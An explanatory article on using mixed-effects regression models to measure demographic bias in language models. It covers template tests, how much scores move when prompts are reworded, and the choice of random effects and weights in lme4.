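# Mixed-effects models for measuring demographic bias in language models

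## How template tests score bias, and what fixed and random effects are

Language models learn from human-written text and absorb its associations between social groups and jobs, abilities or character traits. Researchers often measure this demographic bias with a template test. They write a few sentences with blank slots, fill the slots with words for different groups and different jobs or traits, and compare the numbers the model returns for the finished sentences. The result is usually one number for the gap between two groups, averaged over hundreds or thousands of sentences.

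Those sentences come from a handful of frames and a short list of words, and the researchers could have picked others. Mixed-effects models are regression models for this kind of data. They estimate the gap between the groups and how much the scores vary from frame to frame and from word to word, and they include that variation in the gap's margin of error. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have used these models since the late 2000s because their experiments also rely on a limited set of words to draw conclusions about a whole language.

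### Scoring one sentence

Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, apply a mixed-effects model to template tests, and their names for the parts are convenient. A template is a sentence frame with slots, such as "[person word] is a [job]". The attribute word signals the demographic group: "he", "she", "father", "lady". The target word comes from the domain under test, which may be jobs or, in their own study, traits such as "cautious". With both slots filled, the template becomes a probe sentence: "He is a programmer." (In audits of the decisions that chat models make, a template is longer: one whole decision question, with slots for a person's demographics.)

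Most of these tests are for masked language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. These models are trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. A researcher can therefore hide any word in a sentence and read off the probability the model gives each word in its vocabulary at that position. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) used these probabilities to measure bias in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*.

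Their method takes two readings. Hide the attribute word in "He is a programmer", so that the model receives "___ is a programmer", and read the probability of "he". Suppose it is 0.60 (all the probabilities in this example are invented). That number is hard to interpret alone, because "he" may be a likely opening for any sentence of this shape. So hide the job as well, leaving "___ is a ___", and read the probability of "he" again. Suppose it is now 0.40. The association score is the logarithm of the first reading divided by the second:

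ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Do the same for "she", with invented readings of 0.15 and 0.20:

ln(0.15 / 0.20) = ln 0.75 ≈ −0.288

The score is positive if the job raises the probability of the attribute word and negative if the job lowers it. The difference between the two scores, 0.693 here, measures gender bias for "programmer". "He" is twice as likely as "she" when the job is hidden and four times as likely when it is visible, so the job doubles the odds. The difference is the natural logarithm of 2 because it measures only this doubling and leaves out the preference for "he" that was there with the job hidden.

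Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, hide each word of a compound job title separately, so "medical records technician" becomes three blanks. Shrestha and colleagues also hide any pronoun that would reveal the gender. In "The lady is known for her empathy", they hide both "lady" and "her", but count only the probability at the first blank. Kurita and colleagues and Bartl and colleagues use the labels the other way round, with "target" for the gender word and "attribute" for the job.

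The log ratio became popular partly because an older method, the Word Embedding Association Test, had failed on BERT. That test compares the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words. Kurita and colleagues tried both methods on five associations known from tests on people, such as men with careers and women with family. The older test found nothing significant at the 1% level in BERT, while the log ratio found all five.

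A more sensitive score may still not measure social bias, though. When Bartl and colleagues applied the method to German, scores averaged about 2.1 for female person words and about 1.4 for male ones, and these averages hardly differed between jobs done mostly by women and jobs done mostly by men. German job titles carry grammatical gender (a female firefighter is a *Feuerwehrfrau*), and the researchers concluded that the score reflected grammar.

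### The single average

The English half of the same study shows how researchers usually get from sentence scores to a finding. Bartl and colleagues wrote five templates, including "[person] is a [job]", "[person] applied for the position of [job]" and "[person], the [job], had a good day at work". They chose 18 person words, half of them female, and used US labour statistics to choose 60 jobs, 20 held mostly by women, 20 held mostly by men and 20 with a roughly even split. They then filled the templates with every combination, which made 5 × 18 × 60 = 5,400 sentences.

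They then averaged the scores for each gender within each group of jobs, with each average covering 900 sentences. The bias score is the male average minus the female average. For the evenly split jobs, the averages were 0.05 for male words and −0.35 for female words, giving a bias score of 0.40 in favour of men. For the male-dominated jobs they were 0.16 and −0.83, a gap of 0.99. For the female-dominated jobs they were −0.68 and 0.50, a gap of −1.18 in favour of women.

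The calculation is fine as a description of those 5,400 sentences, but researchers run the test to learn whether BERT associates these jobs with men or women in English generally. We can't tell from the average alone how much it depends on the five templates. Bartl and colleagues list among their limitations that the words of a template affect the score, and they suggest that later work use a broader variety of sentences, perhaps sampled at random.

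Kurita and colleagues tested significance by averaging each target word's bias score over the templates, then shuffling the words between categories to see how often chance would produce as large a gap. The test accounts for differences between words but not between the two or three templates per category, because averaging removes the template differences before the test begins.

### Fixed and random effects

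A small table with invented scores illustrates the statistical terms. It uses two templates from Bartl and colleagues, three jobs, and the words "he" and "she".

| Template | Target word | "he" | "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [person] is a [job] | programmer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| [person] is a [job] | lawyer | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| [person] is a [job] | gardener | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
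| [person] applied for the position of [job] | programmer | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| [person] applied for the position of [job] | lawyer | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| [person] applied for the position of [job] | gardener | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

Every template occurs with every job and both genders, so the design is crossed. The average is 0.30 for "he" and −0.10 for "she", so the single-average analysis gives a bias score of 0.40.

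Gender is a fixed effect here because the study is about two specific levels, male and female, and the regression estimates only the difference between them. The bias score is the coefficient of the gender variable.

Templates and jobs play a different role. The phrase "applied for the position of" is of no particular interest in itself. It is in the table as one of many ways to put a person and a job into the same English sentence, and another researcher would have chosen a different one. Treating template as a random effect means regarding the two templates as draws from a distribution of possible templates and estimating the variance of that distribution (a variance component). Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, describe the same choice for human participants. A repeat of the experiment would bring in different people, so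 the analyst estimates the spread of the population they came from rather than a separate coefficient for each person. Two templates are far too few to estimate a spread with any confidence, but they are enough to show what can vary.

Sentences from the first template average 0.30, and those from the second average −0.10. A random intercept for template lets each template's scores be higher or lower than the overall average of 0.10, by the same amount for both genders. The jobs also differ in their averages (0.30 for programmer, 0.10 for lawyer, −0.10 for gardener), so job can have a random intercept too.

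The gap between "he" and "she" varies too. It averages 0.70 in the first template and 0.10 in the second. A random slope for template lets the gap itself differ from template to template. The name comes from regression: code "he" as +½ and "she" as −½, and the gap between the groups is the slope of the line that joins them. With both kinds of random effect for both templates and jobs, the model for a score is

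score = overall average + template shift + job shift + (average gap + template's change to the gap + job's change to the gap) × gender + error

For "He is a programmer" that gives 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20) × ½ = 0.95, the score in the first row. The error term is zero throughout this invented table, but with real data it is the part of each score that the other terms don't explain.

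In a crossed design, a template with a higher intercept, such as one that raises every score by 0.20, doesn't affect the bias score, because the increase is the same for "he" and "she" and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. A difference in slope, such as a template that widens the gap between "he" and "she" by 0.30, does affect the bias score. Barr and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical reaction times. In the population, people respond 40 milliseconds faster to one type of word than to the other, but one of the four participants shows a difference of 134 milliseconds. Adjusting for that person's overall speed can't account for the extra 94 milliseconds, and with so few participants, it raises the average difference.

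The gender slope can vary only across items that occur with both genders. Each template and each job does, so each has its own gender gap. The word "father" occurs only on the male side, so it has no gap of its own. Statisticians call such words nested within gender. The choice of attribute words can still distort the result, because an unusual word shifts the average for its side only. Pairing "father" with "mother" gives an item that does have a gap.

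### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the psychologist Herbert H. Clark named the mistake of treating the words in an experiment as if they were the whole language. He criticized his own field for making this mistake even though psychologists were careful to treat the people in their experiments as a sample.

Clark illustrated the mistake with a thought experiment from Coleman (1964), which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) describes in full. In it, people perform a task involving words, such as spelling or typing them, equally well on average with all English nouns and with all English verbs. Experimenter A, who believes that people do better with nouns, tests participants on a fixed number of randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Experimenter B, who believes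 the opposite, does the same with his own random sample of words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both experimenters reach a false conclusion by following the textbook procedure.

By chance, her nouns were a little easier than her verbs, and the reverse was true of his words. Each result is real for the words tested. A test with new participants would confirm it, and adding more participants would make it more significant, because this averages out the differences between people but not the chance difference between the two word lists. A's evidence supports only the claim that people do better with her nouns than with her verbs, which is of little interest in itself. To draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, she has to assume that any other draw of words would have given the same result.

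Clark proposed test statistics that account for variation between people and variation between words together. According to Barr and colleagues, his paper helped create a standard requiring psycholinguists to show that a result held beyond the particular words they had used. Others criticized his remedy, for example in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999). Mixed-effects models later let researchers handle both kinds of variation in one analysis.

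A template test usually has no sample of participants, only one language model, which gives the same probabilities each time it receives the same sentence. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of sentences. Suppose that a model has no gender gap on average over all the templates people might write, but that the gap favours men in some templates and women in others. Auditor A writes two templates, fills them with 100 jobs and 20 person words, and obtains 4,000 scores and a highly significant bias in favour of men. Auditor B fills two other templates with the same words and finds a highly significant bias in favour of women. Adding jobs would make each auditor's estimate more precise for the two templates used, but would give no information about the gap in other templates. *Linear mixed models*, a textbook chapter for linguists, states the general rule that repeated observations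 of one item should not each count as an independent piece of information.

Ball and colleagues make the same argument about prompts, after finding that small rewordings changed GPT-4's accuracy at counting by more than chance would explain. They add that the standard formula for a margin of error assumes the analyst has sampled the only thing that varies. If something else also varies, the formula gives a lower bound, and the true margin may be much larger.

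Published results can rest on very few templates. Kurita and colleagues used one template, "[person] is [job]", to test job titles from the 1,000 highest-paid entries in a county payroll. They reported that BERT associated 88.5% of the titles more strongly with "he" than with "she". According to Shrestha and colleagues, studies usually use between two and five templates, and researchers tend to take them from earlier papers. A replication that reuses templates can get the same result every time without showing whether it holds for other templates, just as experimenter A can repeat her study with new participants and the old list of nouns and learn nothing about the nouns she left out.

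## How far measured bias moves with the wording and the words

Rewording a template and running the test again can show whether a result depends on the template. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, did this for four published bias tests. They rewrote each template by hand, keeping its meaning roughly the same, by changing the tense, making active sentences passive, swapping in synonyms, altering the punctuation or adding a harmless phrase. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions and decided by majority vote which to keep. The researchers did not search for wordings that would cause a particular model to make mistakes.

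### The same test in other words

All four tests used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more training data. In the first test, the model rates how positive sentences are, using pairs that differ only in a gendered word, such as "my son" and "my daughter". A t-test then classifies each template by whether its ratings are significantly higher for men, significantly higher for women, or not significantly different. Ratings were significantly higher for men in six of the seven original templates, and the seventh showed no significant difference.

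Rewording changed the category of the result in 13 of the 40 cases. Nine rewordings removed a significant difference in favour of men, three introduced one, and one changed the result from favouring men to favouring women. The category never changed in the 12 rewordings of two templates combined, but the seven rewordings of another template gave three results that favoured men, one that favoured women and three with no significant difference.

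These counts measure how often a published conclusion would change, not how far the gap moved. A template that barely reached significance can lose it after a tiny change. 28 of the 40 rewordings still favoured men, so the average gap over all of them would probably have kept its sign.

The second test measures the size of the gap itself. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence mentions a job and the second replaces it with a gendered word, as in "A doctor bought a coat" and "A woman bought a coat". The right answer is always "neither", and the bias score is the share of "neither" answers for female words minus the share for male words. The original benchmark filled one template in roughly two million ways and gave a score of −0.114. When Seshadri and colleagues put the template in the passive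 ("A coat was bought by a doctor"), the score rose to 0.175.

With two million sentences, the usual margin of error on the bias score of −0.114 is close to zero. Yet switching from active to passive moved the score by 0.289, more than twice its original size, and reversed its sign. The average over the three rewordings was 0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.171. Three rewordings are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but this one is larger than the bias measured with the original benchmark.

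An average over many sentences can also mostly reflect one template. The third test, for detecting toxic comments, had five templates, but one of them ("[name] is a/an [adjective] [identity]") supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences. The smallest template supplied about 100. Its score for unequal rates of missed toxic comments rose from 1.96 to 6.41 after rewording, but the overall figure barely changed.

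### Shifts in the overall score and shifts in the gap

A rewording can shift both groups' scores equally (a random intercept) or change the gap between them (a random slope). In their fourth test, Seshadri and colleagues use the log-ratio score of Kurita and colleagues to count the traits that RoBERTa associates more with men than with women. The test shows that the same rewording can have either effect, depending on the question.

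| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Changing the tense of the wording switches RoBERTa from associating these traits mostly with women to associating them mostly with men. A random intercept can't account for this change in the gap between men and women, because the intercept cancels out of every gap.

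The first column minus the second measures how much more RoBERTa associates men with good traits than with bad ones. This difference is 0.6 points for "is", −4.4 for "was" and 3.4 for "can be described as". It varies by less than 8 points across these templates, while the share of positive traits leaning male varies by 60, because changing the wording mostly shifts both columns together.

The percentages may exaggerate the movement. They count the traits on the male side of zero, so if many traits score close to zero, a small change in all the scores moves many of them to the other side. Analyzing the scores themselves would show how much of the 60 points comes from this.

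A template can also change which words look most biased. That doesn't happen in the invented table of jobs above, where the gaps are smaller in the second template but both templates rank the three jobs in the same order and the two sets of gaps correlate perfectly. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) checked whether real templates agree this way.

They compared eleven templates on BERT. Nine of them, such as "This is the ___", were supposed to carry no meaning of their own. They drew 20 random sets of professions, each with ten jobs from a stereotypically male list and ten from a stereotypically female list. They scored every set with every template, using a version of the Word Embedding Association Test that compares vectors for whole sentences. If two templates measure the same bias, a set of professions that scores high on one should score high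 on the other.

Of the 55 correlations between bias scores from pairs of templates, 35 were not significantly different from zero. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores had a correlation of −0.07. The correlation between "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___" was −0.48, so the sets of jobs that looked more biased in one tended to look less biased in the other.

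The scoring method was partly responsible. When Delobelle and colleagues compared vectors for the inserted word instead of the whole sentence, the correlations rose, in one case to 0.97, and 34 of the 55 were significant. The experiment did not cover the log-ratio score, which they recommend partly because it uses no vectors. With only twenty sets, a real correlation of 0.4 could also easily miss significance. The study used the professions to compare templates and did not test the choice of word list separately, but it cites Antoniak and Mimno (2021), who found that word lists can heavily influence measured bias.

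Weak correlations matter for the statistical model. If the effects of the template and the job on the gap simply added up, as they do in that table, any two templates would rank the jobs in the same order. Where the rankings differ, the gap depends on the particular combination of template and job, and a model without a term for that combination counts the variation as error.

### Newer models

Rewording a question can also change the answers of models newer than BERT and RoBERTa. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotyped statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

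Chat models can give different answers to an identical prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so not all of this variation came from the wording. To measure this effect, Gan and colleagues sent some prompts three times unchanged, and 6.3% of the answers changed. With three different wordings, 10.5% changed. The wording therefore accounts for about 4 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 7.5).

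Across the five wordings, the share of stereotypes that a model endorsed varied by 5 points for the least sensitive model, GPT-OSS 20B, and by 14 points for the most sensitive, LLaMA-3 70B. The ranking of the models changed little. This share is an overall score that pools statements about ten kinds of bias and does not compare one group with another. A wording that makes a model more agreeable in general could raise its endorsement of stereotypes about women and about men by 14 points each without changing the difference between them.

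Gan and colleagues also measured how much an audit gains from spreading a fixed number of answers over more templates. Their 360 templates differed in task, tone and the role the model played, as well as in wording. Audits that took 200 answers from one template missed the average over all 360 by a mean of 10.6 points. The error fell to 6.3 points when the 200 answers came from four kinds of prompt, to 3.8 with nine kinds, and to about 1.9 with all eighteen.

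In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (November 2026) reported results on both kinds of shift in decision models, which return a probability for each of a set of labels instead of writing text. They asked the models to rate places around the world on qualities including the average intelligence of residents, and correlated the ratings with infant mortality, as a stand-in for poverty. A negative correlation means that poorer places got lower ratings. The correlation serves as the measure of bias, as the gap between two groups does in a gender test.

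The researchers worried that a developer might have trained a model to look unbiased on the published prompt only. So they tried four rewordings on 500 places with two commercial models, Jev-1.14 and GPT-6 Luna. These are the results for intelligence when the prompt gave the name of the place:

| Version of the prompt | Jev-1.14, correlation | GPT-6 Luna, correlation | GPT-6 Luna, share answered |
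|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.90 | −0.62 | 88% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.89 | −0.42 | 79% |
| Paraphrased topics | −0.83 | −0.60 | 92% |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.86 | −0.31 | 83% |
| Reversed scale | −0.87 | −0.01 | 64% |

Jev-1.14 answered every question, and its correlation hardly changed across prompts. GPT-6 Luna's correlation ranged from strong to none. Its refusal rate also varied, but the two did not change together. When the prompt gave coordinates instead of a name, reversing the scale raised its refusals from 10% to 61%, while the correlation among the places it rated went from −0.48 to −0.49.

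The reversed scale is a harder test than the others because the model has to treat 0.0 as "highest". Jev-1.14 got this wrong when it rated infant mortality itself, a question with a known answer. GPT-6 Luna got it right, so its drop to −0.01 is less likely to come from misreading the scale, though this is the only one of its ten results close to zero.

Even the steady results for Jev-1.14 depend on using a correlation, which ignores how widely the ratings spread. With place names, ratings were on average 0.70 points from the mean on the original prompt and 0.33 on the reversed scale. The order of the places stayed nearly the same, but the difference in points between rich and poor places must have shrunk by about half, which would change the slope in a regression on the ratings. The main bias score in Wongso and colleagues is the product of the correlation, this spread and the square of the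 share answered. By that formula, the score for Jev-1.14 shrinks from −0.63 to −0.29.

Some gaps persist after rewording. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes an audit that gives a model a dilemma and then a demographic description of one person in it, and counts how often the decision shifts towards that person and how often it shifts away. The imbalance between the two held for six models under three other wordings. The check used only 20 dilemmas and changed only the sentence that introduced the description.

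*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) builds the rewordings into the test from the start. Each prompt has three versions of its header, three of its instructions, three of its footer and two orders for the parts, which makes 54 variants. The text of the benchmark question does not change. With 25 answers per variant, each prompt yields 1,350 answers, and the significance test treats them as dependent. Treating them as independent would repeat the mistake that Clark described.

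### Prompts that mention gender

The rewordings so far were meant to be neutral, and their effect on a score was unpredictable, but other changes push scores in a known direction. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied prompts that make it obvious that gender is the subject. They prompted six open models with a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probabilities the models assigned to "he", "she" and "they" for a person who had it.

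Gao and Kreiss varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. One prompt with neither was "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [attribute] is", and the version that mentioned gender replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". To compare two prompts, they calculated the share of the probability that moved from one pronoun to another, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In most of the models, mentioning gender moved about 0.6 on average, and adding an instruction usually moved less. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where mentioning gender moved very little.

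"They" became more likely and "he" less likely in all six language models, while "she" went up in some and down in others. Gao and Kreiss confirmed the pattern with a linear mixed-effects model that had the language model as its random effect. On their scale of relative change, the shift was 0.11 higher for "she" than for "he", and 0.25 higher for "they" than for "he". The random effect supports generalizing to language models beyond the six, but the regression had no random effect for prompts, so it doesn't support generalizing to prompts beyond those in the study.

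They also reran a published test in which a model chooses between women and men, for instance as the group that prefers a certain field of study. Their only change was to put "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each prompt. They tested four sizes of Google's Flan-T5 on two sets of questions, and all eight bias scores fell. On the first set, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.19 for the largest model and from 0.42 to −0.10 for Flan-T5-large.

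A label that announces the purpose of the test isn't a paraphrase, so its effect isn't more evidence that arbitrary wording matters. Gao and Kreiss think the effect can be explained by differences between text about gender bias and other text in the training data. They don't conclude that the models know they are being tested. An analyst can specify in advance whether a prompt announces the test's purpose, so the regression can include this as a fixed effect, along with the difference between direct and indirect templates. The random effects then describe the variation among prompts of the same type.

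### The choice of words

Researchers also choose the words that fill a template's slots, including the cue that signals the group, which may be a pronoun, a name or an explicit label. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, studied word lists without templates. They used older language models that store one vector per word, whatever the sentence, and measured bias by how close the vectors for attribute words such as "he" or "muslim" are to those for target words such as "manager" or "greedy".

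Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak mainly criticize the Word Embedding Association Test, arguing that averaging first and testing afterwards creates false confidence. For each attribute word, the test takes its average similarity to one set of target words and subtracts its average similarity to another set. It then divides the difference between the two demographic groups' averages by the standard deviation of the word scores to get an effect size.

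To show this, they simulated unbiased data for 16 imaginary attribute words, eight for each group, and 16 imaginary target words, eight in each set. They drew all 256 similarities from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. One such sample gave an effect size of 1.27, and the permutation test usually used with the score gave a p-value below 0.002. When they ran ordinary t-tests on the individual similarities, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.02 for one set of target words and 0.22 for the other. Even the significant difference was small, somewhere between 0.005 and 0.061.

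The averaging explains why the effect size looks so large. Each word's score is an average of eight numbers minus another average of eight, so its standard deviation is

0.08 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.04

That is half the standard deviation of the individual similarities. Dividing the same gap by 0.04 instead of 0.08 doubles the effect size, and longer lists of target words would inflate it further.

It is less clear how often this produces a false finding. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak picked that sample because it was unusual, but they also report that about 38% of 10,000 simulated samples gave an effect size at least as extreme, which is inconsistent with the tiny p-value. They draw the 16 word scores independently from one normal distribution, and by a standard calculation, under 1% of such samples would have an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction. The published effect sizes they quote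 are also higher, between 1.81 and 2.06.

So the simulation is good evidence that a large effect size can come with small differences between words, but weak evidence that the shuffling test often finds bias where there is none. The test also treats the attribute words as a sample but averages over the target words, a problem these simulated data could not reveal. If "nurse" happens to be close to every female word, the result depends on whether "nurse" is on the list, and the p-value doesn't account for that.

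Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model of the individual distances between words. For each attribute word, it estimates four average distances: to stereotypes about the word's own group, to stereotypes about other groups, to ordinary words about people, and to neutral words. The model treats each kind of average as following a normal distribution across the attribute words, and estimates that distribution's centre and spread. This pulls the estimate for a word with few or erratic data towards the centre of its distribution. In a Bayesian model, the analyst starts with a rough expectation for each quantity (here, that distances lie around 1, the value for unrelated words), and the data then narrow it to a range.

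This model has random slopes, in the sense used for templates. Each word has a separate average for each category, so the difference between categories can vary from word to word. The model has no random effect for target words, so it solves only half of the problem with word lists.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak fitted the model to published word lists, using vectors trained on Google News, on Reddit and with the GloVe method. The ranges were wide. For religion, words such as "mosque" or "rabbi" were not systematically closer to stereotypes about their own group than to those about other groups in any of the three sets of vectors. For gender on Reddit, the attribute words were much closer to stereotyped words than to neutral ones, at distances of about 0.6 and 0.9. But male and female words were each about as close to the other gender's stereotypes as to their own.

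They judged these comparisons by whether the 89% ranges overlapped, which they call a crude approximation. This test is also strict, because two ranges can overlap even when the difference between the averages is clearly above zero. A range for the difference itself would have been a fairer test.

The results for single words varied more than the averages did. Some attribute words were closer to the stereotypes about another group than to those about their own. This variation also affected how well debiasing, which adjusts the vectors to remove stereotypes, appeared to work. On the Reddit vectors for religion, debiasing made the overall averages for the four categories similar, but it reversed which stereotypes were closer for "christian" and "jew" and left the pattern for "muslim" unchanged.

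## A model with random intercepts for template and target word

Shrestha and colleagues built a model to keep differences between templates, and between target words, from distorting the measured bias. They wrote it in the notation of lme4, a free package for the statistical programming language R:

association score ~ gender + (1 | template) + (1 | trait word)

The outcome is to the left of the tilde, and the variables that might explain it are to the right. Gender is a fixed effect. In each bracket, the 1 stands for an intercept, which varies across the items named after the bar. Templates and trait words therefore have random intercepts, but the gap between the genders is the same for all of them.

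The researchers wanted to know whether seven masked language models associate positive traits more with one gender than with the other. They sorted the trait words into nine groups of 7 to 17 words, such as empathy and extroversion, and fitted the mixed-effects model separately for each group and each language model. Every fit used six templates and 94 pairs of gendered words, such as "father" and "mother".

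Many gendered words need a word like "the" or "my" before them, and the researchers used whichever one the language model gave the highest probability. If this produced "my father" but "your mother", they added "your father" and "my mother". A group of seven traits has 94 × 2 × 7 = 1,316 combinations per template, and the additions raise the total to roughly 1,500. For conscientiousness in RoBERTa-large, the six templates produced 9,066 sentences.

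### The equation

The formula is shorthand for this equation:

score = β₀ + β₁ × gender + T + W + e

β₀ is the overall average. With gender again coded as +½ for male words and −½ for female words, β₁ is the bias score, and Shrestha and colleagues call a positive one a bias against women. T is the template's shift, W is the trait word's shift, and e is the error. Apart from the missing terms that let the gap vary, this is the equation for the invented job scores in the first section.

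The model treats the shifts and the errors as draws from normal distributions centred on zero:

T ~ N(0, σ_T²)  W ~ N(0, σ_W²)  e ~ N(0, σ² / weight)

σ_T² and σ_W² are the variance components for templates and trait words. They can be findings in their own right. *Machine individuality* (2026) fits a similar model to ratings of words by several language models, with repeated ratings of each word. It divides the variance into differences between words that all the models share, a general tendency of each model to rate high or low, reactions of particular models to particular words, and noise. Shrestha and colleagues report bias scores and effect sizes but no variance components, so readers can't tell how much their six templates differed.

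### How lme4 fits the model

lme4 estimates five numbers: β₀, β₁ and the standard deviations σ_T, σ_W and σ. The procedure, which Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe, starts from a guess at the ratios σ_T/σ and σ_W/σ. Given that guess, lme4 finds the averages and shifts that minimize

sum of (weight × error²) + sum of T² ÷ (σ_T/σ)² + sum of W² ÷ (σ_W/σ)²

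The errors are smallest when the shifts follow the data closely, but large shifts increase the other two sums. This penalty is heaviest when the guess is that templates or trait words differ little. lme4 then calculates how well the guess accounts for the data as a whole and tries other guesses until it finds the best one.

By default, lme4 scores the guesses by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the values that make the observed data most probable, but it tends to underestimate variances because it measures spread around averages estimated from the same data, and data are always closer to their own average than to the true one. The usual sample variance formula corrects for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. REML makes a similar correction for all the fixed effects, here β₀ and β₁.

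For the error variance, REML divides by the number of sentences minus two, which makes no practical difference with 9,066 sentences. The correction matters more for the variance between templates, because there are only six. In a balanced design, maximum likelihood in effect divides by 6 where REML divides by 5, so the maximum likelihood estimate is about a sixth lower. REML removes this bias, but an estimate from six templates is still imprecise.

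The individual shifts are not among the five numbers. As *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) explains, standard software estimates the variance of the random effects directly and can work out the separate intercepts afterwards. Because of the penalty, each estimated shift is closer to zero than the raw average for that template would suggest. Ignoring the weights and the trait words, the estimate is

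estimated shift = observed shift × n / (n + σ²/σ_T²)

where n is the number of sentences from the template. Say σ is 2 and σ_T is 0.5, so that σ²/σ_T² is 16. A template with ten sentences that average 1.0 above the rest gets an estimated shift of 0.38. With 1,500 sentences, the estimate is 0.99.

This pull toward the mean, called shrinkage, therefore changes the template estimates in the trait study very little. Shrinkage is more useful when there are many items with few observations each. *DEPART* (2026), which compares 7 language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, uses random intercepts for the hundreds of pairings of model, benchmark and language. Estimating each pairing as a fixed effect would fit noise, while shrinkage moves estimates based on little data toward zero.

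### Weighting sentences by how expected they are

Shrestha and colleagues also weight each sentence. One template can produce both ordinary and odd sentences, and they argue that the ordinary ones should count for more. They measure oddness by pseudo-perplexity, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Masked Language Model Scoring* as a counterpart to the perplexity of left-to-right language models.

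To calculate it, hide one token (a word or a piece of a word), read the probability the model gives that token in its place, put it back and move on to the next. Then average the logarithms, reverse the sign and take the exponential:

pseudo-perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | all the other tokens) )

N is the number of tokens. Salazar and colleagues define the measure for a collection of sentences, and *SLING* (2022) gives the version for a single sentence. For a sentence of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the average logarithm is −1.07 and the pseudo-perplexity is 2.9.

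The weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities (0.34 in the example), which equals 1 divided by the pseudo-perplexity. In BERT-large, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and a weight of 0.556, while "She is a concerned person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 13.8 and a weight of 0.072. The first weight is about 7.7 times the second.

Shrestha and colleagues describe pseudo-perplexity as the exponential of a sum, but they probably meant an average. With a sum, a value of 1.8 would require BERT to give every word in the sentence a probability above 55%, including "considerate" in "She is a considerate person", where dozens of other adjectives would fit.

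lme4 divides the error variance by the weight, so with these weights the variance is σ² × pseudo-perplexity. In the model, the "concerned" sentence therefore has 7.7 times the error variance of the "considerate" one, or 2.8 times the standard deviation, and has less influence on the bias score. If the gender gap were 0.2 for "considerate" and 0.9 for "concerned", with the same weight for both genders, the unweighted average would be 0.55 and the weighted estimate 0.28.

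Weights of this kind suit measurements that differ in precision, such as readings from a good and a bad thermometer. A language model's probabilities have no such measurement error, because the same sentence always gives the same result. The error in the mixed-effects model is the variation that gender, template and trait leave unexplained, including the effect of the particular gendered word. This variation may well be larger in unusual sentences. An analyst could check this by comparing the spread of the errors at different levels of pseudo-perplexity, but Shrestha and colleagues don't report doing so. They justify the weights by how common the sentences are, which doesn't show how noisy the scores are.

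If the gender gap is the same in common and rare sentences, the weights affect only the precision of the estimate. If the gap differs, the weights change what is estimated, from the average gap over all the probe sentences to a gap that mostly reflects sentences to which the language model assigns high probability.

The study has some evidence that the gap varies with pseudo-perplexity. The researchers divided the 9,066 conscientiousness sentences for RoBERTa-large into pseudo-perplexity bins of width 5 and analyzed each bin separately. The gap was significant in all four bins below 20 but rarely in higher ones. The average bias score in the four lower bins was −0.95, compared with −0.77 for the full set. Part of the pattern may come from sample size, since the higher bins contain fewer sentences, which makes a gap of the same size harder to detect. Fitting the model to the full set with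 and without weights would have been a more direct test.

It is reasonable to measure bias in common sentences, but these weights are a rough way to do it. Survey researchers use a different kind of weight. In *Weighted Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, the American Institutes for Research's documentation for the R package WeMix, a weight is ideally the inverse of a unit's chance of selection, so that a person from an undersampled group stands for more people. WeMix and lme4 fit the same model only when there are no weights. Weighting by the geometric mean is also a much milder adjustment than weighting by probability. For two five-token sentences, a ratio of 7.7 between the geometric means corresponds to a ratio of about 26,000 between the products of the probabilities.

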